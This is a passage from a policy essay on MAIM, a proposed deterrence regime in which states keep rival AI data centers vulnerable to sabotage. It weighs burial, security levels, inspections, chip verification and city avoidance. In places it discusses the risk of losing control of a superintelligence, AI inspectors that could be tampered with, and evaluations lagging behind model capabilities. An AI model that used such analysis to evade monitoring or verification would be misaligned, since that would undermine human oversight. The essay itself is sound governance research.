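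The money is less of an obstacle than it sounds. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from IAPS, where Delaney works, American data center operators already plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it in AI data centers. Burial might therefore cost about as much as the industry spends in a year or two. A government that feared for its survival could find that money, but it could not recover the lost years.

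Hendrycks and Khoja see an advantage in the expense of hardening an AI project against sabotage. A state that tries to harden its project has to divert resources from research, so the threat of sabotage slows it down even if nobody carries out the threat.

Satellites could detect the digging, as they detected the construction of large radars under the ABM Treaty. A rival that spots an enormous excavation with a power line running to it has time to object before the site is finished. After that, the site will be much harder to attack.

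If burial is as impractical as the paper claims, signatories would give up almost nothing by banning it, much as the ABM Treaty's limits took little from an American government whose Senate was barely willing to fund two sites. The ban would matter only once a state was willing to bear the expense of burial, and that state would then have a strong reason to refuse the ban.

A ban on buried data centers would not keep a finished model exposed, because any government could put a copy of the weights in a vault. IAPS describes a frontier model's weights as terabytes in size, which fits on a few ordinary disks. It would be hard to protect the mass of chips needed to train the next model, or to run very many copies of the present one, in the same way. Mutual vulnerability would have to keep those chips exposed.

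### A threat can do the work of concrete

A state can also deter sabotage without protecting anything, by threatening terrible retaliation. The reader who defended MAIM calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising.

A little arithmetic explains the name. Let V be what a rival gains if its sabotage succeeds and p the chance of success. Let L be what the rival loses if the victim retaliates and q the chance that the victim does. Sabotage is worth attempting only if

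p × V > q × L.

Suppose V is 100, L is 300, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1. The expected gain is 60 and the expected loss is 30, so the rival attacks. Burial or better security might cut p to 0.2, which lowers the expected gain to 20, less than the expected loss. But the victim could also deter the attack by raising q to 0.3 with a credible threat to retaliate. The expected loss would then be 90, more than the original gain of 60, even though the data center is as easy to hit as before.

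A government that relies on such a vow still leaves its rival the safer option of covert sabotage. Perfecting its computer security instead would not stop missiles. If it does both, it removes most of the options for attack that MAIM depends on.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States has already left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, in the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review. Their alternative to MAIM would combine such threats with hardening and with keeping China uncertain about where and how to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines.

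An agreement could do little about such threats, because no government will promise to ignore an attack on its own soil. A government might at most promise to respond proportionately and not treat the disabling of a data center as an act of war, but it could retract that promise in a single speech during a crisis.

### How secure is too secure?

The argument over computer security takes its common vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. The report counts 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights and defines five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a project at that level could probably stop.

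| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
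| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL5, the top level, is much more demanding than the level below because its attackers have a hundred times the budget. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements, assumes they also have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. It says only that an SL5 project "could plausibly thwart" them. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a project at SL5 as the priority target of a state's hackers.

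When Hendrycks announced *Superintelligence Strategy*, he advised governments to favour "terrorist-proof" security over "superpower-proof" security. He granted that SL5 has benefits but called it a remarkably daunting task and arguably much less crucial than SL3 or SL4. Staffing is part of the difficulty. He noted that many researchers at American AI companies have family in rival countries and that many others would fail to get a security clearance, so superpower-proof vetting would exclude some of the people a project most needs.

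This is advice about priorities, and someone with no interest in MAIM could accept it. Delaney goes further and advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue SL5 at all. His reasons are that a rival is less likely to panic about a project it can see into, and less likely to use missiles if it has a working cyberattack.

The gap between SL4 and SL5 suits MAIM rather well. A project at SL4 would keep out criminals and the routine operations of foreign intelligence services, but a superpower that saw the project as a mortal danger could still get in by making it one of its few top-priority operations. The superpower could then sabotage the project in an emergency, but doing so routinely would take too many resources. But a rival also needs routine espionage to find out whether there is an emergency. If its spies normally fail, it has to guess or use one of its best operations to find out. Supporters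 of MAIM would therefore need another source of information, such as inspections, to go with SL4.

RAND designed its scale to measure protection against theft, which further limits its use here. A data center could guard its weights very well and still depend on a piece of equipment that a vandal could break.

### Thieves, third states and insiders

The main objection to deliberately limiting security is that anyone else who finds a weakness left open for Beijing can exploit it too. Some evidence supports this objection.

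*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, Time) describes a year-long study of American AI data centers that the consultancy Gladstone AI finished in 2025. Gladstone's researchers visited one data center with former special forces personnel. They described one attack, withholding its details, that might cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion facility out of action for six months to a year. Data center operators and officials also told them about two real cases. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a large company's AI data center. In the other, an attempted attack on a single component would have shut down a similar facility for months if it had succeeded.

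A superpower can afford $20,000, but so can a criminal gang or a small terrorist group. If the estimate is roughly right, the vulnerability that is supposed to reassure China also exposes American AI to groups that have no part in the standoff and nothing to lose from ending it. Greg Allen, a technology specialist at a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already stolen intellectual property from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, by hacking.

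Theft worries the critics even more than disruption, because nobody can take a stolen model back. A company may not know who has its secrets, and its government may not know they were stolen. IAPS cites OpenAI, which did not report a significant 2023 breach to the authorities because it judged that the intruder was acting alone.

Hendrycks would treat states and terrorists differently. Powerful states can deter one another, so a project doesn't have to be secure against all of them. But terrorists can't be reliably deterred, so they have to be kept out. He therefore wants SL3 or SL4 security for everyone, and close tracking of advanced chips so that a group that did steal a model would have little hardware to run it on.

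This is a good answer for ordinary criminals. An SL3 project should withstand a ten-person gang with a million dollars, and bringing every frontier project up to that standard would still leave them all vulnerable to a superpower. The projects would have to fix the weaknesses Gladstone describes, which are cheap to exploit, but MAIM does not depend on those. Chip tracking helps less than it seems, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and IAPS warns that a state that stole the weights could easily use them.

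The answer does not work for third states. Russia also has first-rate hackers, and no level of security would let China's in but keep Russia's out. Hendrycks and Khoja might accept this, since they suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On that view, some leakage helps keep the peace. But an American project would then have to satisfy every capable state at once, and the most nervous of them would decide when it had gone too far.

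Supporters and critics also disagree about whether theft by a rival is harmful. The reader who defended MAIM counts stealing a model's weights as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two sides. That makes sense if the danger is that one state will dominate the rest. But theft increases the danger that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, because a second government then has the system and may take less care with it. The two fears behind MAIM normally support the same policy, but they conflict over theft, and anyone more afraid of losing control has good reason to want the weights secured.

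A project that locked up its weights would still leak its other valuable secrets, the algorithmic insights that let it train a better model with the same chips. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such insights. The insights are spread across source code, documents, experiments and employees' memories, and some are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. A rival would probably go on learning a good deal from a project with well-guarded weights, which weakens the case for leaving the weights exposed to reassure that rival.

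### What could the text of an agreement forbid?

The ABM negotiators wrote rules about objects that satellites could count, and some of the AI restraints would fit this pattern. Governments could define a large data center by its electricity supply, and then agree not to put more than a certain thickness of rock or concrete over one or station interceptors within a certain distance of it. Satellites would catch most violations. Dispersal is less tractable, because companies already build in many places to get electricity and permits. Negotiators would have to distinguish a project that spread out to survive an attack from one that spread out to find power, and the two might look identical from above. (If a company can train one model across many sites, the distinction matters even more.)

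An agreement to limit computer security would have nothing suitable to count. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design for an SL5 facility that would run trained models. Its main features are strict barriers between parts of the system, links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction, and communication protocols mathematically proved correct. Any of these would frustrate a blackmailer in exactly the same way as a Chinese intelligence officer, and a bank or power station might want them to keep out blackmailers. An agreement would have to ban one-way links to keep projects vulnerable to their rivals, and the ban would also expose those projects to criminals.

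Personnel checks raise the same difficulty. A company that watches for unusual access to sensitive files in order to catch an employee bribed by a gang will also catch one working for a foreign state.

Negotiators could try to limit how secure projects are, without restricting particular defences, by agreeing that neither side would go beyond SL4. But a security level is a judgement about whether an attack would succeed, and the owner of a project may not know how secure it is. According to IAPS, Chinese state hackers have got into critical American networks and stayed there unnoticed for months or even years. A company could prove that it fell short of SL5 by revealing a flaw that only a superpower could exploit. The company would then want to fix the flaw, its rival would want it left open, and anyone else who heard about it might learn how to use it.

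A limit on results would also be easy to break. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. It would protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and leave the United States the option of reaching SL5 "if it becomes strategically important to do so". That is sensible from an American point of view, but to a Chinese official it would look as if the United States had stopped one step short of the forbidden level and kept what it needed to take that step.

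An agreement could instead sort defences by what they protect. Security engineers distinguish between keeping information secret, keeping it unaltered and keeping a system running. The agreement could allow any measure that served the first two purposes and forbid those that would keep a data center running through an attack. RAND's design would probably be allowed, since its stated aims are secrecy and integrity. Negotiators could write this rule fairly clearly, and it answers the objection about thieves.

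It would also limit a rival to attacks that shut a site down, ruling out espionage and covert tampering with models. Owners would have to fix the weaknesses that are cheapest to exploit anyway, because criminals can use them too. The rival's remaining options would then become more expensive and more violent, until it had little left except missiles, which is the situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against. So the limits easiest to define and verify, those on concrete and interceptors, would preserve the most dangerous kind of sabotage, while the milder kinds depend on weaknesses that cannot be named in a treaty.

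A shared off-switch would escape this problem in principle. Each side could protect its projects as strongly as it liked against everyone else, because its rival would hold a key to the switch. But the rival would have to be certain that the owner could not secretly disconnect the switch, which would require deep access to the hardware. The owner would hesitate to give even an ally this power, because anyone who stole the key could turn off a superpower's most advanced AI, and the government holding it might use it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

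Hendrycks and Khoja ask states to refrain from hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which makes the rival's reaction the test and avoids the need for a list of prohibited defenses. Elsewhere in the essay, they defend imprecise red lines by pointing out that the law restrains people even though it is full of loose terms such as "reasonable". The comparison is fair, but in law a judge eventually decides what was reasonable. The nearest equivalent under the ABM Treaty, the Standing Consultative Commission, could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar even though the rule was fairly precise. A dispute about whether a company's new encryption amounted to a drastic escalation would be much harder to resolve.

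For this reason, an informal understanding would probably serve MAIM better than a treaty. Governments could agree on the few things that satellites can see and leave computer security unrestricted. They would then have to accept that their mutual vulnerability to cyberattack depended on SL5 being hard to achieve, since no one would have promised to preserve that vulnerability.

### Governments are hearing the opposite advice

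Most specialists who work on AI data centers want them to be harder to attack, partly to prevent theft and partly so that the centers can withstand an attack and keep working. Some strategists think this resilience is a safer basis for peace than vulnerability.

IAPS consulted 21 experts in computer and hardware security and concluded that the data centers now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers and recommended that Western governments develop one in stages, starting with current good practice and ending with protection against states. It also wants public money for defensive research, reporting of breaches and near misses, and a shift away from key components made in China. A ban on defenses could be stretched to cover even this last measure. Gladstone expects that China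 would delay shipments of replacement parts after an attack, particularly if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. An American company that bought its transformers elsewhere would make sabotage less effective, but few people would regard changing suppliers as a belligerent act.

IAPS notes that security is cheaper and simpler to build into a data center from the start than to add later. Edouard Harris, one of Gladstone's authors, told Perrigo that dozens of sites might be impossible to bring up to the necessary standard, which he called "a brutal gut-punch". For supporters of MAIM this is reassuring, since a state that has built exposed data centers can't quickly secure them.

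RAND says its secure facilities could be built today with proven technology. But they would have limited connections to the outside world, software that rarely changes and tight restrictions on who may enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. They are also meant for inference (running a finished model), and new models would be trained elsewhere, in more exposed buildings.

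That division may not be enough for MAIM, because much of the work in an intelligence recursion is running thousands of copies of an AI researcher, which is inference. A facility with fixed software and poor connections would be awkward for research, since researchers constantly change their code and need chips for experiments. But if engineers found ways around those limits, the activity that rivals most want to be able to stop could move into the buildings that are hardest to sabotage.

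So far these are mostly designs and recommendations. The exposure that MAIM requires still exists, and nobody had to negotiate it. IAPS attributes it to companies spending too little on preventing breaches, because each company bears only part of the damage that a breach does to the country and to its competitors. Former employees told Gladstone that weak controls at AI companies stem from a "cultural bias towards speed over security".

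Voters around Boston and Chicago helped to stop the Sentinel missile defense system, but there is no such opposition to better data center security. The companies that would have to install it are holding it back because they are in a hurry, and a government that decided AI was vital to national security could overrule them or pay them for the delay. A president who wanted to preserve mutual vulnerability would have to take the stranger step of telling the country's own security agencies to stop at SL4 while a rival's hackers were at work.

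## Why accept transparency that helps a saboteur?

A government that lets a rival inspect its AI projects may convince the rival that they are harmless, but it also shows the rival how to attack them. Fear of that exposure has wrecked many arms control talks. Supporters of MAIM still want more openness because they expect rivals who lack information to act on suspicion.

### What else an inspector sees

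*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) tries to explain why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though they could share the savings. Fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections had no military side effects, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

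Inspections do reveal information that could help an attacker. A deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there will be no deal. The trade-off is worst where a banned activity resembles a permitted one or shares a building with other secret work.

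Iraq in the 1990s was an extreme case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The security office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already placed its own people on inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would therefore have shown Washington how to target Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this misreading contributed to the 2003 war.

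Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces partly to hide how dangerously low its military stocks were. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards. The ABM Treaty largely avoided the problem in the same way, since each side relied on national technical means.

The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles did require inspectors. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The two governments settled for much less access. At a missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. The Americans knew the system could miss some violations but judged that it would catch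 enough. Most proposals for inspecting AI projects are attempts to design something like that sensor.

### Why exposure might keep the peace

In an ordinary arms treaty, anything inspectors learn about how to attack a site only harms its owner. Under MAIM, being exposed also benefits the owner, because a rival that expects to be able to stop a project next year can wait to see what it becomes. If the owner is about to protect the project from sabotage, the rival has to decide now whether to stop it, on whatever evidence it has.

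Openness also makes a change of course easy to notice. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an inspected state can expel the inspectors before it starts to arm. This denies its rival fresh information for an attack but also alerts the rival at once. That alert is valuable to Hendrycks and Khoja, who would treat a refusal of transparency combined with hardening as proof of belligerence. Iraq's experience is a reason not to read too much into the alert, because a government can also refuse inspectors out of fear.

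The bigger difficulty is that a rival able to stop a dangerous project can also stop a harmless one, and the owner has no assurance that it won't. Sharing information may make a rival less hostile but also better at attacking. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses this trade-off in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He lists deliberately vulnerable AI infrastructure among the ways to reassure China, but cautions that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

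### When does disclosure prevent an attack?

A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose that a rival attacks a project if

q × s × D > K.

Here q is the probability the rival assigns to the project being dangerous, s is the chance that sabotage would work, D is the harm the rival fears from a dangerous project, and K is what the rival would lose by attacking, including through any retaliation. The left-hand side is the harm the rival expects to avoid by attacking. Let D be 100 and K be 20, and consider two harmless projects that differ in how much suspicion they arouse and how much their owners disclose.

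| Project | q | s | q × s × D | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project, closed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 24 | Yes |
| First project, after strong disclosure | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | No |
| Second project, closed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 18 | No |
| Second project, after weak disclosure | 0.25 | 0.9 | 22.5 | Yes |

Disclosure makes sabotage easier in both cases, raising s from 0.6 to 0.9. The first project's owner reveals enough to remove most of the rival's suspicion, so the rival no longer has a motive to attack. The second project's owner shows the rival the buildings in detail but gives little evidence of their purpose. This project was safe while it stayed closed, but the disclosure leads the rival to attack it.

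Disclosure must therefore reassure the rival more than it exposes the project to sabotage. If s rises by half, q must fall by more than a third for the rival to be less inclined to attack than before. With s at 0.9, the rival holds back only if q is below about 0.22.

Now suppose the project really is a bid for dominance, and inspections raise q to 0.9. If s is also 0.9, the left-hand side is 81 and the rival attacks, as MAIM intends. But if the inspections had left s at 0.6, the left-hand side would still be 54, well above the cost of 20. The rival has reason to attack as long as s is above about 0.22. A supporter of MAIM therefore has good reason to keep projects from becoming invulnerable, but little reason to make sabotage easier than it already is. Ideally, inspections would inform the rival about a project's aims without affecting its ability to attack.

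Mueller points out that defences deter poorly when an attacker would lose little by trying, since even a slim chance of success may then justify an attack. If inspections revealed a covert option that cut that loss, K, from 20 to 8, the rival would attack the first project even after strong disclosure, because 9 is more than 8.

The model treats the decision as a single choice, but a real rival can often wait for more information. A rival at 22.5 might hold off if inspectors were due back next month. Regular visits are therefore more useful than one thorough tour. After a single tour, the rival would still have a good map of the site, but its evidence about what was happening there would become increasingly out of date.

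### Overflights, AI inspectors and declared chips

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand that rivals allow inspections. A project's owner might accept an inspection it disliked to avoid being sabotaged on suspicion. They suggest several ways to check a project, mostly in outline.

One model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists it among the abandoned treaties that had stabilised competition between East and West. Overflights would suit large data centers, which are easy to photograph, and could provide some reassurance by helping to confirm that a state had declared all its large sites. But a photograph shows a building's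 size, cooling and power supply, and almost nothing about what the chips inside are computing. At a site the rival already knew about, overflights would therefore help a saboteur more than they would reassure a diplomat.

A second proposal is closer to the missile sensor. An AI system would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied with its declared limits. The two governments could erase the AI inspector or keep it permanently inside the building, whereas a human inspector would leave remembering any trade secrets they had learned. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible".

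Each government would still have to trust the inspector. The owner would worry that a system supplied by its rival might do more than inspect, and the rival would worry that the owner had tampered with the system or shown it false records. Jointly built software would have to run on hardware that both sides trusted. Both sides would also have to agree on a question precise enough to have a yes-or-no answer, which might include whether a training run is larger than the declared limit but not whether a project is destabilising.

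Most large data centers serve ordinary customers, and Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spare them. To show which ones these are, a state could declare how many advanced chips it had, where they were and what kind of work each group of chips did. Inspectors would then look for unexplained gaps or a sudden shift from serving customers to training. The hardest case would be an intelligence recursion, because thousands of copies of an AI that does AI research would use much the same chips, and run in much the same way, as thousands of copies of a customer-service assistant. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to see what the copies were working on, which is among the things companies guard most closely.

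### How far had the tools got by the end of 2026?

Researchers had produced many designs but no system that two hostile governments could rely on. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections could often replace them. Inspections are awkward for MAIM because sending people into a site is the form of verification most likely to reveal something useful to a saboteur.

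*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a workable scheme. Data centers would install hardware used only for verification, and rivals would share a separate, mutually verified data center where they could run checks without seeing each other's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and use. If one layer failed, the others might still catch a violation.

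By mid-2026 some of the designs were more concrete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic plan for a gateway device. Taps on the network cables would capture the data going into and out of a cluster of AI chips, and the device would turn this data into a record that both sides could trust. Investigators could later use the record to test the owner's account of what the chips had been doing, but someone would still have to judge whether the activity broke a rule.

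*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how that later step might work. A closed auditing environment would repeat parts of the recorded computation, check whether the results matched, and release only a limited finding. The system relies on repetition, cross-checks and physical monitoring until it becomes practical to use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Engineers could fit this equipment to existing data centers fairly quickly, which matters because rivals may act soon after they become alarmed.

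Verification has obvious weak points. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification warns that today's AI chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. It adds that AI capabilities are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so even an inspector with full access to a model might misjudge how dangerous it is.

Some less technical tools seem more useful than one might expect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some aimed at hidden projects and others at declared organisations and chips. They include international search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. MIRI finds it especially promising to automate the code reviews so that their findings do not expose private information. A credible insider who reported that a company had no secret project could also make a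 rival less suspicious without revealing the layout of the company's building.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, doubts that better instruments will solve the problem. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) he asks for "filterability", meaning that an inspected state could confirm for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. An analyst could combine even bare reports of compliance with satellite pictures, power use and job advertisements to infer a laboratory's schedule. AI will make such inferences easier, and the analyst could re-examine old data as AI improves.

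Daley expects this to set off a cycle. A state that fears what a rival might infer will provide less information. The rival will then be less certain that the state is complying and demand more access, which will make the state more fearful. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could measure tremors but couldn't determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept. The two sides eventually agreed on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

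In the model's terms, the two governments in 1963 were arguing about how low q had to be. A similar argument over AI would be harder, because the threshold also depends on s and K, which each side would keep secret. An owner could disclose a lot and still not know whether it had disclosed enough to be safe.

American and Chinese leaders have begun to talk, but about less demanding matters. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to open a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).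 An incident channel would let a government explain a suspicious event, but its rival could not independently check the explanation.

On 24 November 2026, Chinese, American and British researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which groups verification mechanisms into oversight, technical proof and checks built into infrastructure. They say these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. It is encouraging that Chinese and American researchers could write such a paper together, since each government would need to trust the equipment. But MAIM is supposed to hold until better arrangements are ready, and for now it would have to do so largely without these tools.

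### Can a rival see what it needs to see?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that a state tracking a rival's progress could easily miss a real bid for superintelligence or mistake a harmless project for one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least offers ways to reduce it. This reply answers some of Arnold's four objections better than others.

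He first argues that monitoring chips, computing power and data centers, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, could miss progress from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials admitted that it surprised them. Counting hardware could also cause a false alarm. If China bought a huge stock of chips for a national cloud service, Washington might conclude that it was rushing to build superintelligence.

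Hendrycks and Khoja propose watching for an intelligence recursion rather than for progress in general. This is a better target because a large fleet of AIs doing research would need a great many chips, however clever its algorithms were. But a rival counting those chips from outside could not tell whether AI was doing all of a company's research or nine tenths of it. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish AI that assists researchers from AI that replaces them, and mainly people with access to the company's internal records could see which was happening.

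Arnold's next concern is that a project might go from a breakthrough to superintelligence in days, as some theorists think possible, and its rivals might not notice until it was too late to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it proves shorter, states could agree on earlier limits with a wider margin of safety. Months would be long enough to sabotage a project, but perhaps not to negotiate access, inspect it and argue over the findings. Earlier limits would allow more time for this, but they would also cause more false alarms because more harmless projects would cross them.

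Arnold also expects work on superintelligence to be spread out. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and several more in Europe, some with many sites. Chinese intelligence has an easier job than American intelligence, because American companies are badly protected and leading Chinese firms have close ties to a secretive state. American analysts can at least study the many models that Chinese companies release openly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help if development becomes less centralised in the far future. Arnold objects that a deterrent should not depend on tools that may arrive too late.

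Hendrycks and Khoja say little about dispersal itself, though they describe recent verification research as early but promising. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests the problems that remain. It divides verification into keeping known chips under control, preventing uncontrolled purchases of new ones and finding hidden computing capacity. It then examines how little computing power a violation can require before each task becomes infeasible. Dispersal may matter less than Arnold fears because today's largest projects are so big, but more efficient algorithms could make it more important.

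The imbalance between open and closed societies also existed during the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States wanted inspections because it already revealed so much, while the Soviet Union resisted them. Beijing might likewise ask why it should accept inspections when it already learns a good deal from lax American security. The United States could respond by protecting its companies better, but that would remove some of the exposure that MAIM depends on.

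Arnold's last objection is that spying can cause a crisis. An agent who enters a company's network to gauge its progress can also steal its work and help a rival catch up. The company's government may not be able to tell whether the agent came to observe or to steal, and either side might spread false information to appear further behind than it was. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rival technology even when the stakes are low, and would not stop if MAIM were abandoned. They hope that agreed verification will eventually supplement espionage. They are plainly right that the spying would continue, but verification depends on tools that would let a state learn about a rival's progress without learning how to copy it.

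The reply shows that dropping MAIM would not make rivals' projects easier to understand. But Arnold's criticism also applies to the order in which MAIM's measures would arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to improve their cyberattacks on AI projects, which governments can do alone and in secret, whereas reliable inspection needs new equipment and an agreement. If states followed this advice now, s would rise before anyone could do much about q, much as it does for the second project in the table. The risk of an attack caused by misjudgement could grow even though every government involved was trying to strengthen deterrence.

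Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the threat has to come first, since states will not "rush to implement verification mechanisms without a strong cause". Fear of sabotage could provide that cause, but it could also persuade a government to put protecting its project first. Once it had begun to do so, the government would be less willing to let inspectors study its defences.

### The arms control "dead zone"

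Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also have a chapter in the RAND and Perry World House collection, consider traditional arms control unworkable for AI. Their argument builds on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for limiting its military ones. The two properties that matter most are whether an observer can tell military and civilian versions apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. When the versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, close inspection exposes other economic and military activities. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and place AI in it.

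They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking a general-purpose AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner used it. The same model might serve banks, intelligence agencies and the air force.

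This may be too pessimistic for the largest AI projects. Daley places big computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to identify, and biotechnology, where the same vat can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster is easy to see, but its workload is hard to identify. Rivals could probably verify that a cluster exists and how large it is without learning too many of its owner's secrets. Verifying what it is for would reveal far more, and MAIM depends most on that information.

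Vaynman and Volpe would make military uses of AI easier to recognise and leave AI itself alone. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry verifiable digital marks, run on distinctive hardware or keep auditable records. Companies would have selfish reasons to join, such as gaining access to government contracts and avoiding exclusion from a market. The chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost American firms $600 million a year.

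This could make AI-equipped drones or missiles easier to count, but it would do little for MAIM. The project that rivals fear most might be a commercial company's attempt to automate its own research, which involves no weapon for a military label to mark. Vaynman and Volpe also say their cartel could work only if the first state to build human-level AI does not gain a massive advantage over the rest, whereas MAIM assumes that it would.

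Daley sees the same obstacle to his own more modest proposal that the United States and China declare their largest training runs in advance. Both might welcome advance notice if neither expected a small lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, the country that was behind would still want notice, but the leader would give up its chance of winning by providing it. Under MAIM, the leader would open its project to inspection only if it feared sabotage and also trusted its rival not to attack after a clean report.

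## Would placing data centers far from cities reduce the danger?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to build large AI data centers in remote areas, a policy they call city avoidance, so that an attack on one would not put a city "into the crossfire". Remote sites might also keep a limited attack from growing into a war, because a government that sees missiles heading for a big city may conclude that the people there are the target and retaliate.

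Placing data centers far from cities fits MAIM because it protects people while leaving the data centers as easy to hit as they would be in a suburb. Hendrycks and colleagues also note this vulnerability when they criticise plans for an American superintelligence project in a desert compound, which they describe as "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". A state can also place its data centers far from cities without its rival's consent, and the rival can check by satellite whether it has done so.

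### Missile silos near Tucson and Wichita

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a precedent, writing that the nuclear superpowers deliberately put missile silos and command facilities far from major population centers. The American record only partly supports this.

The best-known American statement about sparing cities is a speech that Robert McNamara gave at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) said the aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy "the enemy's forces, not … his civilian population". The United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society, giving Moscow a strong reason to spare American cities. Unlike city avoidance, which concerns where to build data centers, this policy concerned where to aim weapons. According to a magazine's introduction to *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, the remarks caused a furor and he soon played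 the idea down. By 1967 he was measuring deterrence by the share of the Soviet population that American weapons could kill.

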